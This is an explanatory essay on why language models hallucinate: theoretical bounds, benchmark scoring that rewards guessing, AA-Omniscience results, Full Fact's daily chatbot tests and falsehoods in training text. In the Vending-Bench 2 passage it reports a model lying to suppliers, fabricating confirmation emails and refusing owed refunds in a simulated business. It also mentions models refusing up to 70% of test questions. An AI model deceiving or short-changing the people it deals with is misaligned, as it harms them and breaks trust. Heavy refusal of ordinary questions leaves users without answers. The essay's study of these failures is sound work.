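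δ is likely to be small after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals how steeply the training loss changes when one scales the probabilities of all the model's high-probability statements up or down together. If δ isn't close to zero, this simple rescaling would lower the loss, and pretraining should find it. They also reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. The assistants people use have had such further training, so the bound does not strictly apply to them.

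A large δ doesn't make a model truthful, though. If a model gives 1 January as the birthday of everyone who isn't in its training data, its δ is large and the bound is too weak to be useful, but nearly all of those answers are wrong. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, generalised this point. Using the 2024 framework, they proved that a model that gives probability to statements outside its training data will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. They also proved that more data alone can't prevent this as long as the model keeps producing such statements.

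The proof assumes that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays but plainly false for arithmetic, where a model can work out a sum it has never seen. The framework also defines a fact as anything the source of the training text could have produced, so a true statement that the source would never produce counts as a hallucination.

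The bound is also weak for some kinds of question. A true-or-false question has one right answer and one wrong one, so |𝒱|/|ℰ| is 1 and the first inequality gives nothing useful. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple choice. The error rate they bound is an average over questions, weighted by how often they come up in the training text, so users will see fewer errors than average if they ask mostly about famous people and more if they ask about obscure ones.

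### Why grading discourages "I don't know"

If models can avoid errors by abstaining, training on feedback is the obvious place to teach them to do so. The second half of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that this hasn't worked better because of how tests are scored. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know." If a model's confidence in its best answer is *c*, its expected score is *c* for answering and 0 for abstaining, so guessing never lowers its expected score.

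Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA, and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its guidelines, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, but a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so a hallucination may well score higher than an honest "I don't know". Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since guessing still scores better on average than abstaining when the search finds nothing.

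Their remedy is to take off *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer and to state the confidence threshold *t* in the instructions. Answering then pays if

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *c*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *c*)*t*, and adding *ct* to both sides leaves *c* > *t*. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues mistakenly print 2, which is the penalty for a threshold of two thirds.) At 80% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 60%, it is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain.

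Under right-or-wrong scoring, the assistant that guessed on the clerk's questions about bridges beats the one that abstained, 7 to 6. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, the one that abstained scores 6 − 3 = 3 and the guesser scores 7 − 9 = −2.

Stating the threshold matters because the best behaviour depends on it. With a hidden penalty, whether a cautious model scores higher than a bold one depends on what the penalty is. Once the penalty is stated, answering exactly when confidence is above *t* is the best policy at every threshold. An auditor can check whether a model follows this policy by running the test at several thresholds and comparing accuracy with errors, without asking the model how sure it is.

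The arithmetic is beyond dispute. The claim that right-or-wrong benchmarks keep models hallucinating is more speculative, because Kalai and colleagues don't train a model under each scoring rule and compare the results. The claim also depends on how far developers train models towards benchmark scores, which the paper doesn't measure. Penalties for wrong answers help only where a model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. A model that is 95% sure of a falsehood will state it at any confidence threshold up to 95%. The AA-Omniscience test is an attempt to measure how often current models abstain when they should.

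### Claims that no model can avoid hallucinating

Kalai and colleagues reject the stronger claim that every model must hallucinate. One counterexample is a program that answers only what it can from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. This program would never hallucinate, although it would be a poor assistant.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, conclude that "hallucination-free LLMs are mathematically impossible". Their first proof uses an old technique called diagonalisation. They number all possible models and all possible questions, then define the correct answer to question 0 as something other than model 0's answer, the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's, and so on. Every model is then wrong at least once, whatever its design or training data.

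The proof constructs this "truth" from the models' own answers, and there is no reason to think that facts about birthdays or bridges behave this way. Showing that a model makes one error among infinitely many questions also does not show how often it errs. And if model 7 abstains on question 7, the proof counts that as a hallucination, which is why the database and the calculator are not counterexamples to it.

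A second theorem extends the result to infinitely many errors per model, but its proof doesn't work as printed. It matches question *k* with model *k* mod (*k* + 1), which is always *k*, so each model still gets only one question designed to make it err. A sequence that returns to every model infinitely often would fix the proof.

The third theorem is more relevant to real use, because programmers do ask whether a loop will terminate. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. A model that must answer yes or no to such questions will therefore be wrong on infinitely many of them. But a model that answers only when it can find a proof, and otherwise abstains, makes no errors here either.

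Having to say something new doesn't always lead to endless errors. In one branch of theory, an algorithm sees more and more valid strings from an unknown language and must produce new valid ones, without ever being told about its mistakes. As Panigrahi and Wei (2026) note in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, some algorithm can do this with only finitely many errors if the candidate languages can be listed one after another. This is compatible with the singleton bound. The result doesn't cover independent birthdays for infinitely many people, because the possible ways of assigning them can't all be put in a list.

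Kalai and colleagues' theorem is narrower than the claims that errors are inevitable, and much more informative. It gives an error rate for ordinary facts under a training method that developers use.

### Experiments that vary the singleton rate

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relation directly. They began with bigram models, very simple programs that choose each item based only on the one before it, and trained each on 10,000 film records listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. As they raised the singleton rate from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly in a straight line, from about 0 to about 50%. The theorem permits this share to be well below the singleton rate because miscalibration rose too.

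They then fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies, with singleton rates between 15.5% and 99.8%. Lower rates again went with fewer hallucinations.

Since the bound subtracts miscalibration, Miao and Kearns also tried to induce it deliberately. In one run with a singleton rate of about 28%, they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times during the last third of training. The hallucination rate of the model, T5-Small, dropped by about 40%. When asked directly for a fact, the model was about as accurate as before the change, but it missed the further gains that ordinary training would have brought.

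The 40% figure is close to a best case. Repeating examples late in training made hallucination worse in two versions of GPT-2, whose basic design most current language models share. Repeating them early helped, but by only 8% to 10%, and doing both helped none of the four models. These experiments measure hallucination as the share of false statements in text that a model writes freely, so a model can lower its rate by writing repeatedly about the few people it has learned best. Miao and Kearns warn that the repeated facts might start to appear everywhere.

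All four language models are old and have fewer than a billion parameters. The paper lists its reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", which matches the initials and affiliations of Kalai and Vempala, so the review was probably not very independent of the theory. The experiments are good evidence that more singletons lead to more hallucination in small models, but poor evidence of how large the effect is in a current model.

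Removing singletons may also lead a model to make fewer discoveries. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues trained models from two open-weight families to propose chemical formulas with given properties, or DNA sequence changes that would produce a given pattern of gene regulation. A proposal counted as a discovery if it exactly matched a result in test data from after the model's knowledge cutoff. Models whose training data had a higher singleton rate made more discoveries.

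Their reason is that discoveries and hallucinations both come from the probability that a model puts on statements it hasn't seen. The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true makes discovery practically impossible, so they replace it with a "frontier" of plausible candidates. If half the candidates that a model proposes from this frontier are true, it will produce, on average, one hallucination for every discovery. Developers building a reference work might therefore reasonably want different training data from those building a research assistant.

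### Errors about facts the model has stored

Missing facts account for only some errors. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) suspected that a model can have the fact it needs and still follow a more familiar association. They tested this in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, whose theory differs from that of the similarly titled 2025 paper. Many models, for instance, advise someone who wants to wash their car to walk to a car wash 50 metres away, presumably because short distances usually go with walking.

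In one test by Hu and colleagues, each question gives a description that fits two similar scientists equally well, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. The model has to pick the other. On 2,925 questions, eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models chose wrongly between 2.5% and 37% of the time. In many cases, a model that had chosen the wrong scientist answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. A second test used 500 everyday problems like the car wash problem, and error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

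This is good evidence that models make errors about facts they can recall, which counts against the premise that errors come from gaps and mistakes in the data. It neither supports nor undermines the theorem of Kalai and colleagues, which sets only a minimum error rate for base models. The rates shouldn't be applied to ordinary questions, because Hu and colleagues designed their questions to trap the models and gave them no option to abstain.

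Their explanation for the errors is less well supported than the existence of the errors. They offer a theorem that the more frequent association in the training text prevails. But they assume that the wording of the question does not shift the balance between the two candidates, which leaves little to prove.

### False statements in the training text

Kalai and colleagues assume error-free text in order to show that errors arise even then, and they expect real text to make matters worse. Mohsin and colleagues put a number on how much worse. If a share η of the training examples is false, they claim that the expected hallucination rate is at least

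$$\eta\left(1 - O\!\left(\sqrt{d/n}\right)\right)$$

where *d* is the capacity of the model and *n* the number of examples. As *n* grows, the bracket approaches 1, so even unlimited data would leave an error rate of η. They cite studies that put η at 2% to 3% for common collections of web text.

They give no proof, and the claim is not true in general. Suppose 100 documents give the year a bridge opened, and three of them have it wrong. A model that reproduces those proportions will state a wrong year 3% of the time, as the formula predicts, but a model that always gives the most common answer will never state a wrong year. The supposed floor therefore needs an assumption much like the calibration condition in the theorem of Kalai and colleagues, and a developer can avoid the floor by having the model choose its most probable answer.

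That works only when most of the documents are correct. If 60 of the 100 documents repeat a popular myth, the most common answer is wrong, and the error rate on that question is far above η. A singleton fact has no majority, so if the only document that mentions the bridge contains a misprint, the model has nothing to correct it with.

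## Knowledge and guessing measured separately: the AA-Omniscience test

Kalai and colleagues wanted tests to take off points for wrong answers, so that blind guessing would no longer improve a model's score. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis launched a test that does this. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) gave 36 language models 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics and reported separate scores for each model's knowledge and how often it guessed.

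### How the test works

The questions cover business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A program built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote them from official documentation and other authoritative publications. It then revised or discarded questions that were too easy, ambiguous or tied to the wording of one source. For example, a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law had several possible answers, so the program narrowed it to a 2020 Privy Council case. Each remaining question has one short answer, such as a name, a date or a number.

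The models have no documents or web search, so they must rely on stored knowledge. The prompt asks for just the answer, but states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorts the replies into four classes. For example, one question asks for the heating value of a type of coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place. The reply "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If a model replies that it would need to check a table to be certain, the grader marks the question as not attempted.

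A correct answer earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1 point, while partly correct answers and abstentions score 0. The net score (officially the Omniscience Index) is the average points per question times 100, so it runs from −100 to 100.

Under Kalai and colleagues' rule, if a wrong answer loses 1 point, a model raises its expected score by answering whenever it is more than 50% confident. The AA-Omniscience prompt doesn't state this threshold, so a model that read the prompt as "answer only if you are 90% sure" would lose points by being too cautious.

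### What the hallucination rate means

Let *A* be a model's accuracy. Its hallucination rate, *H*, is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right:

$$H = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The hallucination rate is the percentage of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, although headlines often give the impression that it covers all the model's answers. Gemini 3 Flash attracted attention in December 2025 for a rate of 91%, and VICE's *Google's Gemini 3 Flash Is Smart, Fast, and Weirdly Dishonest* had to explain that the model was still very accurate. Artificial Analysis later listed its accuracy as 54%. Out of every 100 questions, then, it didn't get 46 right, and it gave wrong answers to 91% of those, or about 42. It therefore answered about 96 questions, and roughly 44% of those answers were wrong.

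Since *H*(1 − *A*) is the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly,

$$\text{net score} = 100\,\bigl[A - H(1-A)\bigr]$$

If we ignore partly right answers, the share of wrong answers among those the model gives is

$$\frac{H(1-A)}{A + H(1-A)}$$

This is the formula for the residual error, with 1 − *H* in place of the catch rate. A model that abstains is in effect checking its own drafts and withholding the doubtful ones. (The match is exact only if it never withholds an answer that it would have got right.)

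On 24 April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed GPT-5.5 with an accuracy of 57% and a net score of 20. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model answered 37 questions in 100 wrongly. It didn't get 43 right, so *H* is 37/43, or about 86%. Of the 94 answers it gave, about 39% were wrong.

On 1 November, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) gave Gemini 4 Carbon a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. Solving 0.54 = *A* − 0.11(1 − *A*) gives an accuracy, *A*, of about 59%. Carbon therefore answered between four and five questions in 100 wrongly, or about 7% of the answers it gave. These results are calculated from rounded scores rather than published, and the two models took different versions of the test.

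### A year of scores

The table uses the same arithmetic for other models. Values marked ≈ are calculated, and the last column ignores partly right answers.

| Model and date of scores | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original version** | | | | |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, Nov 2025 | 16% | 26% | ≈ −6 | ≈ 58% |
| GPT-5, Nov 2025 | 39% | 81% | ≈ −10 | ≈ 56% |
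| Grok 4, Nov 2025 | 39% | 64% | ≈ 0 | ≈ 50% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, Nov 2025 | 36% | 48% | 4.8 | ≈ 46% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Nov 2025 | 53% | 88% | 13 | ≈ 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Mar–Apr 2026 | 55% | ≈ 49% | 33 | ≈ 29% |
| GPT-5.5, Apr 2026 | 57% | ≈ 86% | 20 | ≈ 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Sept 2026 | 67% | ≈ 73% | 43 | ≈ 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Sept 2026 | 63% | 51% | 44 | ≈ 23% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, at launch | 51% | 15% | ≈ 44 | ≈ 13% |
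| **Version 1.1** | | | | |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Nov 2026 | 68% | ≈ 69% | 46 | ≈ 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, Nov 2026 | ≈ 59% | 11% | 54 | ≈ 7% |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 got the same share of questions right, but GPT-5 answered 81% of the rest wrongly, compared with 64% for Grok 4. Claude 4.1 Opus answered slightly fewer questions correctly than either but had the best net score because it abstained more. Larger models tended to be more accurate, as in the test on references, but they didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates.

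Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that refused every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues see this as a weakness of the scoring and suggest that a future version might take off only half a point for a wrong answer. But the ranking also describes the models fairly, because someone who loses as much from a false answer as she gains from a true one would have been better off with no answers to these questions than with those of the other 33 models.

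Gemini 3 Pro, released the same month, had an accuracy 14 points above the previous record, but its hallucination rate was 88%, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. A test that counts only right answers would show the gain in accuracy but not the continued guessing. In December, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored highest on the company's own suite of factuality tests and made 35% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro in the "Parametric" part.

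The next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, guessed less often than Gemini 3 Pro but knew about as much. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis listed accuracy of 55% for the newer model and 56% for the older one. By the arithmetic above, the newer model answered about 22 questions in 100 wrongly, compared with about 39 for the older one. If Google had made Gemini 3 Pro abstain on 17 more questions in 100, chosen at random from those it answered, it would have lost about ten right answers and avoided only seven wrong ones. The newer model gave about 17 fewer wrong answers and almost as many right ones, so it must have had some information about which of its answers were likely to be wrong.

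I think this pair is the best evidence in the table that guessing can fall sharply without a matching rise in knowledge. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) describes the model as the next iteration in the Gemini 3 series, so the two probably have much in common. The comparison counts against the first step of the optimistic argument, that wrong answers come from gaps and mistakes in the data. The gaps seem to have stayed about the same size here, but the newer model filled far fewer of them with false statements.

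In early September, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 led the rankings on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, mainly because of how much they knew. When they didn't get a question right, both still gave a wrong answer at least half the time instead of declining to answer.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Google Gemini 4 Argon* reported a hallucination rate of 15% and an accuracy of 51%, compared with 51% and 63% for GPT-6 Astra. (Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* gives Astra's hallucination rate as 54%, but 51% fits its net score better.)

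These figures give Argon and Astra the same net score, 44. Per 100 questions, Astra gives 12 more right answers than Argon and about 12 more wrong ones, which cancel out only because the test weighs them equally. If the test deducted 3 points for each wrong answer, as might be appropriate in a pharmacy, Argon would score 29 and Astra 6. If it deducted only half a point, because the user looks everything up anyway, Astra would lead 54 to 47.

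How Google achieved the change is unclear. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, summarises the company's model card and safety report, in which hallucination rates are down by more than two thirds. The drop from Gemini 3.1 Pro's 49% to Argon's 15% is about that size, although Google may have used other tests. The summary says only that the training data and methods were the usual ones, so it is not clear whether Argon abstains more because of different feedback, different data or something else.

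In October, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which leaves out questions that have become so easy that they no longer distinguish the leading models. Most models score lower on it although they are no worse, so scores from the two versions can't be compared. On the new version, Argon's hallucination rate is 4%, the lowest on the leaderboard. Its accuracy can't be much above 48%, or its net score would be among the top three.

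Removing easy questions doesn't explain the fall from 15% to 4%. *H* counts only questions that a model did not get right, so removing the others doesn't change it. Either an unusual number of Argon's wrong answers were on questions that Artificial Analysis removed, or something else changed, such as the model or its settings. It is also unclear why Fable 5.1's accuracy rose by a point when the easy questions were removed.

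As of 1 November, Carbon had the best net score (54), ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 (48) and Fable 5.1 (46). Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy (68%). Argon had the lowest hallucination rate (4%), followed by Carbon (11%) and Command A+ (14%). The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) called Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, which confuses the net score with the hallucination rate. Newer models have come out since, including Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Google promises will have lower hallucination rates, according to T3's *Google's new AI model cuts hallucinations and promises faster responses*.

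### The trade-off between answering and abstaining

A model can lower its hallucination rate by answering only when its confidence is higher, but it then loses some right answers too. Suppose a well-calibrated model is asked 100 questions. Its confidence in its best answer is 95% on 40 of them, 60% on 20 and 20% on the other 40.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong share of answers given |
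|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 58 | 42 | 100% | 16 | 42% |
| Answer if more than 50% sure | 50 | 10 | 20% | 40 | 17% |
| Answer if more than 90% sure | 38 | 2 | 3% | 36 | 5% |

The model has stored the same facts in all three rows, yet its accuracy ranges from 58% to 38%. So AA-Omniscience doesn't fully separate knowledge from guessing. Argon's accuracy is 12 points below Astra's either because it has stored fewer facts or because it answers only at a higher level of confidence, and we can't tell which from the published scores. We could find out by also running the test with a prompt that requires an answer to every question.

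OpenAI found the trade-off between refusing and hallucinating in 2025 when it compared its models with Anthropic's. Claude models refused as many as 70% of the questions in OpenAI's hallucination tests, while its o3 and o4-mini models refused fewer but hallucinated more. Refusing often didn't make the Claude models reliable, because their accuracy was still low on the questions they answered.

The table of real scores contains a similar case. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate at launch, but it got so few questions right that about 58% of its answers were wrong. That was slightly more than for GPT-5, even though GPT-5 guessed three times as readily. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, is a more extreme example. Its hallucination rate in September was 1%, the lowest on Artificial Analysis' page and far below that of any leading model. A model this small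 can't have stored much, so it presumably abstained on nearly everything. If it got only 2% of questions right, a third of the few answers it gave would still be wrong.

A low hallucination rate alone is therefore no evidence of truthfulness. To judge how far to trust an answer, a reader needs to know the share of attempted answers that are wrong, which also depends on accuracy.

### Difficult questions and a helpful prompt

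These error rates overstate how often the models err in everyday use, because the questions were meant to be ones only an expert could answer. Results from several companies' models were also used to keep the set difficult, so a question those models happened to miss was more likely to stay in. This may have lowered the scores of the 2025 models relative to later ones, which could account for some of the rise in net scores since then.

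The prompt, on the other hand, tells models that "I don't know" is better than a mistake. Few people begin a conversation that way, and without that encouragement models may well guess more. The grader is also lenient about guesses that come with a warning. In one example from its instructions, a model says it doesn't know who invented a certain thought experiment but that it could have been either of two philosophers, and this reply counts as not attempted. A model can therefore lower its hallucination rate by hedging, although a hedged guess is also better for the reader than a confident one.

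All the questions are in English, and many of the sources are from English-speaking countries. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the questions' style might suit OpenAI's models, because GPT-5 wrote them. The model with the best overall score also may not be the best in a particular field. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science.

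There is little sign that developers trained their models on the test's questions. Artificial Analysis originally published only 600 of the test's 6,000 questions. When it launched version 1.1, it compared the scores of 86 models on the public and private questions and found a correlation of 0.991, with an average difference of 0.2 points. Models trained on the public questions should have done noticeably better on those than on the private ones.

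This comparison can't detect a subtler kind of preparation, in which a developer rewards the model for abstaining on short factual questions without improving its behaviour elsewhere. Business Standard's *Google grapples with employee skepticism about new Gemini model* cites employees with a more general doubt about Gemini 4, which they found did less well in real work than on benchmarks. Google disputes this, and the employees' examples were about coding, so they are weak evidence about factual answers.

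### Few false answers, but lies in a simulated business

AA-Omniscience does not penalize a model for abstaining on a trivia question. Argon did much worse in other settings, where a false statement can bring a reward. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, had it run Vending-Bench 2, a simulated vending-machine business scored by its final bank balance. According to the Russian-language article *Новую ИИ-модель Google Gemini 4 Argon раскритиковали в первый же день* (2026), Argon lied to suppliers, fabricated confirmation emails and refused refunds for faulty goods. In its reasoning on one refund, it concluded that it should ignore the customer because paying would reduce its balance. It came third, behind two OpenAI models.

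This simulation shows that Argon, the model with the lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard, can lie, as the models in the MASK test did under pressure. But it was a simulation with a single goal, so it doesn't show how often Argon would lie to an ordinary user. Google claims to have improved honesty in Carbon, the next model, and Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity* mentions that Google's evidence includes a test for "unsupported claims".

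### Questions with known answers

Artificial Analysis can compute a hallucination rate because it has the answer to every question. A developer who wants to train a model to abstain also needs the answers, because rewarding "I don't know" in the right places requires knowing which answers would have been wrong. The developer can look up the heating value of coke, but nobody has an answer key for whether a new drug will work or whether a company should move its factory. Nobody can score abstention on such questions until events settle them, if they ever do. A model may carry over its caution from closed questions to open ones, but AA-Omniscience doesn't test this.

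Abstention also does not prevent confident errors, which make up about 7 in every 100 answers Carbon gives.

Most of the questions are about settled facts. In the original set, fewer than 2% relied on information that first became available in 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a model handles current news.

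## False and outdated information: five chatbots questioned daily for ten weeks

Most of the answers in AA-Omniscience stay the same from year to year. Answers about welfare payments or heads of government can change, so a model may learn one correctly and still be wrong a year later. Staff at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from a new benchmark. The test began in mid-July 2026 and covered ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the results. That makes about 7,700 answers if nobody missed a day.

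The questions ranged from simple facts to contested civic topics such as voter ID and asylum support. Full Fact's staff assessed the answers by hand on five criteria: whether the claims were accurate, whether the chatbot gave its sources and admitted uncertainty, whether the information was current, whether the answer stayed the same from day to day, and whether it was balanced and avoided spreading misinformation.

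Many of the answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the core falsehoods behind some of the more sensitive civic questions. A likely reason is that well-known false claims attract rebuttals, so the training text and the web contain both the claim and its correction. The chatbots did worse on less dramatic points. They gave old figures as current ones, named sources inconsistently, and presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied to all four nations.

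### A faulty sum, an old payment and a former prime minister

One question was how many migrants had arrived in the UK by small boat in the first half of 2026. Most of the models gave correct figures, but on 4 August Gemini answered 12,210. Full Fact worked out that Gemini had subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July from the running total of 14,526 up to 1 August. That total included arrivals on 1 August, so Gemini's figure covered January to June plus one day in August.

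A total that was three days old can't have come from training, so Gemini must have looked it up. The retrieval worked, but the model then introduced an error by calculating its own figure instead of quoting the official one. A reader has little chance of noticing, because the number is about the right size and is too high only by the number of people who arrived on 1 August.

The second error was in the weekly living allowance for asylum seekers. Several chatbots gave it as £8.86, which is 11% below the £9.95 rate the government introduced in June 2025. More than a year after the change, Gemini and Claude still presented the old rate as current in some answers.

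A model can make this error even when its training data has no gaps or mistakes. Every page that gave £8.86 before June 2025 was correct at the time, and a model may well have learned both rates without learning which one is in force. Searching doesn't necessarily help, because it can return old pages that are still online.

On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. A model whose training ended before July could only get the new name from a search. Even with later text added to the training data, the old answer would remain more common for a long time. Starmer took office in July 2024, so if writers mention the prime minister at a steady rate, two months after the handover there are 24 months of text naming him and two naming Burnham. A model that goes by the most common answer would then name Starmer until the summer of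 2028. Choosing the most common answer protects against a few misprints, but it fails when the correct answer has changed, so the model has to take the dates of the documents into account.

Chatbots have made this kind of error for years. Tech.co's *Study* describes a BBC test in which ChatGPT said Rishi Sunak was still prime minister and Copilot said Nicola Sturgeon was still Scotland's first minister. The Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election* reports that in 2024 ChatGPT said political parties had to declare donations above £7,500, although the threshold had risen to £11,180 the previous November. Nearly everyone in Britain would notice the wrong prime minister, but few would notice the wrong threshold or asylum rate, and people who ask about those are likely not to know the answer.

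### The same tone for right and wrong answers

Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, sees the chatbots' tone as the main problem. They sound equally confident whether an answer is right, out of date or about something that hasn't happened yet, so readers can't tell from the tone which answers to check. Adding a date would often fix this. "The rate was £8.86 in May 2025" is still true today, and readers can see from the date that the figure may have changed.

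Asking again on another day can reveal some errors that a chatbot's tone hides. Several models, asked when England last won a major football trophy, answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer is 2025, when the women's team won its latest European title. A reader who gets both answers knows that at least one is wrong. But most people ask only once, and asking again would not expose a chatbot that gives the same wrong answer, such as £8.86, every day.

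The Open Data Institute, a research organisation, studied chatbots' answers to questions about British public services and found that they rarely said they didn't know. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, the institute also warned that people tend to follow incorrect advice from automated systems, either because they overlook signs of an error or because they trust the system more than themselves.

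Twenty-two questions about British affairs are too few to rank the five chatbots. The test is more useful for identifying kinds of error, because repeating it daily revealed that some came and went, which a single test would have missed.

### Why a larger store of text can carry more falsehoods

Kalai and colleagues proved that a base model will make some errors even if its training text has none. Real training text also contains falsehoods, and collecting more text brings in more of them. If the false share stays constant, true and false documents increase at the same rate, so the added falsehoods alone needn't make a model less truthful.

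Falsehoods are unevenly spread, so the relevant figure for a given question is the share of false documents among those that deal with it. Suppose 150 documents in a collection of a billion repeat an invented quotation, and no others mention it. They make up 0.000015% of the collection but all it contains about the quotation.

The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* describes a similar case from August 2025, when NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods and rates news sites, audited ten chatbots. One question was whether Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had likened Moldovans to a flock of sheep. He hadn't, but six of the ten repeated the claim as fact. The claim came from the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites.

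The network published about 3.6 million items in 2024, according to Mezha's *ChatGPT, Meta AI та інші чат-боти брешуть вдвічі частіше*, a Ukrainian news report. The report also cites an American Sunlight Project investigation that found the sites awkward for people to use. The investigators took this as a sign that the sites were meant for AI systems rather than human readers.

AI has also made falsehoods easier to produce. Full Fact's *What's the harm?*, a study with the University of Westminster, found that confirmed or suspected AI content accounted for 24% of the charity's fact checks between January 2025 and March 2026, up from 8% a year earlier. Fact checkers choose what to investigate, and much of this content was video or audio, so the figures don't measure how much of the text that developers train on is false. But they suggest that developers can't count on newer data being more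 accurate than older data.

### Popular misconceptions, and what has changed since 2021

Many falsehoods in training text are things that people believe. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception, on subjects including health, law, finance and politics. People answered 94% of them truthfully, and the best model answered 58% truthfully. The largest models were generally the least truthful.

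This was unusual, since larger models did better on most other language tasks. But it would make sense if the false answers came from the training text, because a model that imitates that text better also repeats its popular myths more faithfully. Lin and colleagues therefore expected further training with a goal other than imitating web text to improve truthfulness more than making models larger would.

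Later research found that the trend can reverse once models are large enough. Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, examined where this happens, using 63 base models from 16 families. A family here is a series of models of different sizes with similar designs and training. For truthfulness, Amin used the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, and for reasoning HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short passage. The "coupling" of the two is

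$$\gamma = \frac{\text{change in TruthfulQA score}}{\text{change in HellaSwag score}}$$

from one model size to the next in the same family. If the larger model gains 10 points on HellaSwag and loses 2 on TruthfulQA, γ is −0.2, and reasoning has improved at the expense of truthfulness. In the OLMo family, the model with 7 billion parameters scored 13.9 points higher on HellaSwag than the one with 1 billion, but both scored 31.1% on TruthfulQA, so γ was 0.

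In 14 families with standard training, Amin found that γ was negative for small models and positive for large ones. He describes the change with the formula γ = γ₀ log₁₀(*N*/*N*<sub>c</sub>), where *N* is the number of parameters and *N*<sub>c</sub> is the critical size at which γ crosses zero. The critical size was 0.12 billion parameters for OPT, 1.7 billion for BLOOM, about 3.5 billion for Pythia and 7 billion for Falcon. Two families trained on curated data, Phi and Qwen3, showed no conflict at any size tested. Amin concludes that developers can move the critical size, or remove the conflict, by choosing training data more carefully.

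The reversal is less certain than it appears from these figures. In Pythia, the family Amin studied most closely, the 95% interval for the critical size runs from 2.9 to 13.4 billion parameters. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion, so the data are compatible with no reversal in the family. Across all eight Pythia models, the correlation between reasoning and truthfulness was −0.989, so any recovery among the largest models was small at most. Amin presents OLMo as independent confirmation but calibrated the predicted boundary on OLMo's own scores.

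The evidence on curation is weaker still. Qwen3 did better than Qwen2.5 at a similar size, but the two generations differ in more than their data, and Amin acknowledges that the comparison can't isolate the effect of curation. TruthfulQA has also been public since 2021, so newer training sets may contain its questions or discussions of them. A model trained on the answers would appear more truthful than it is.

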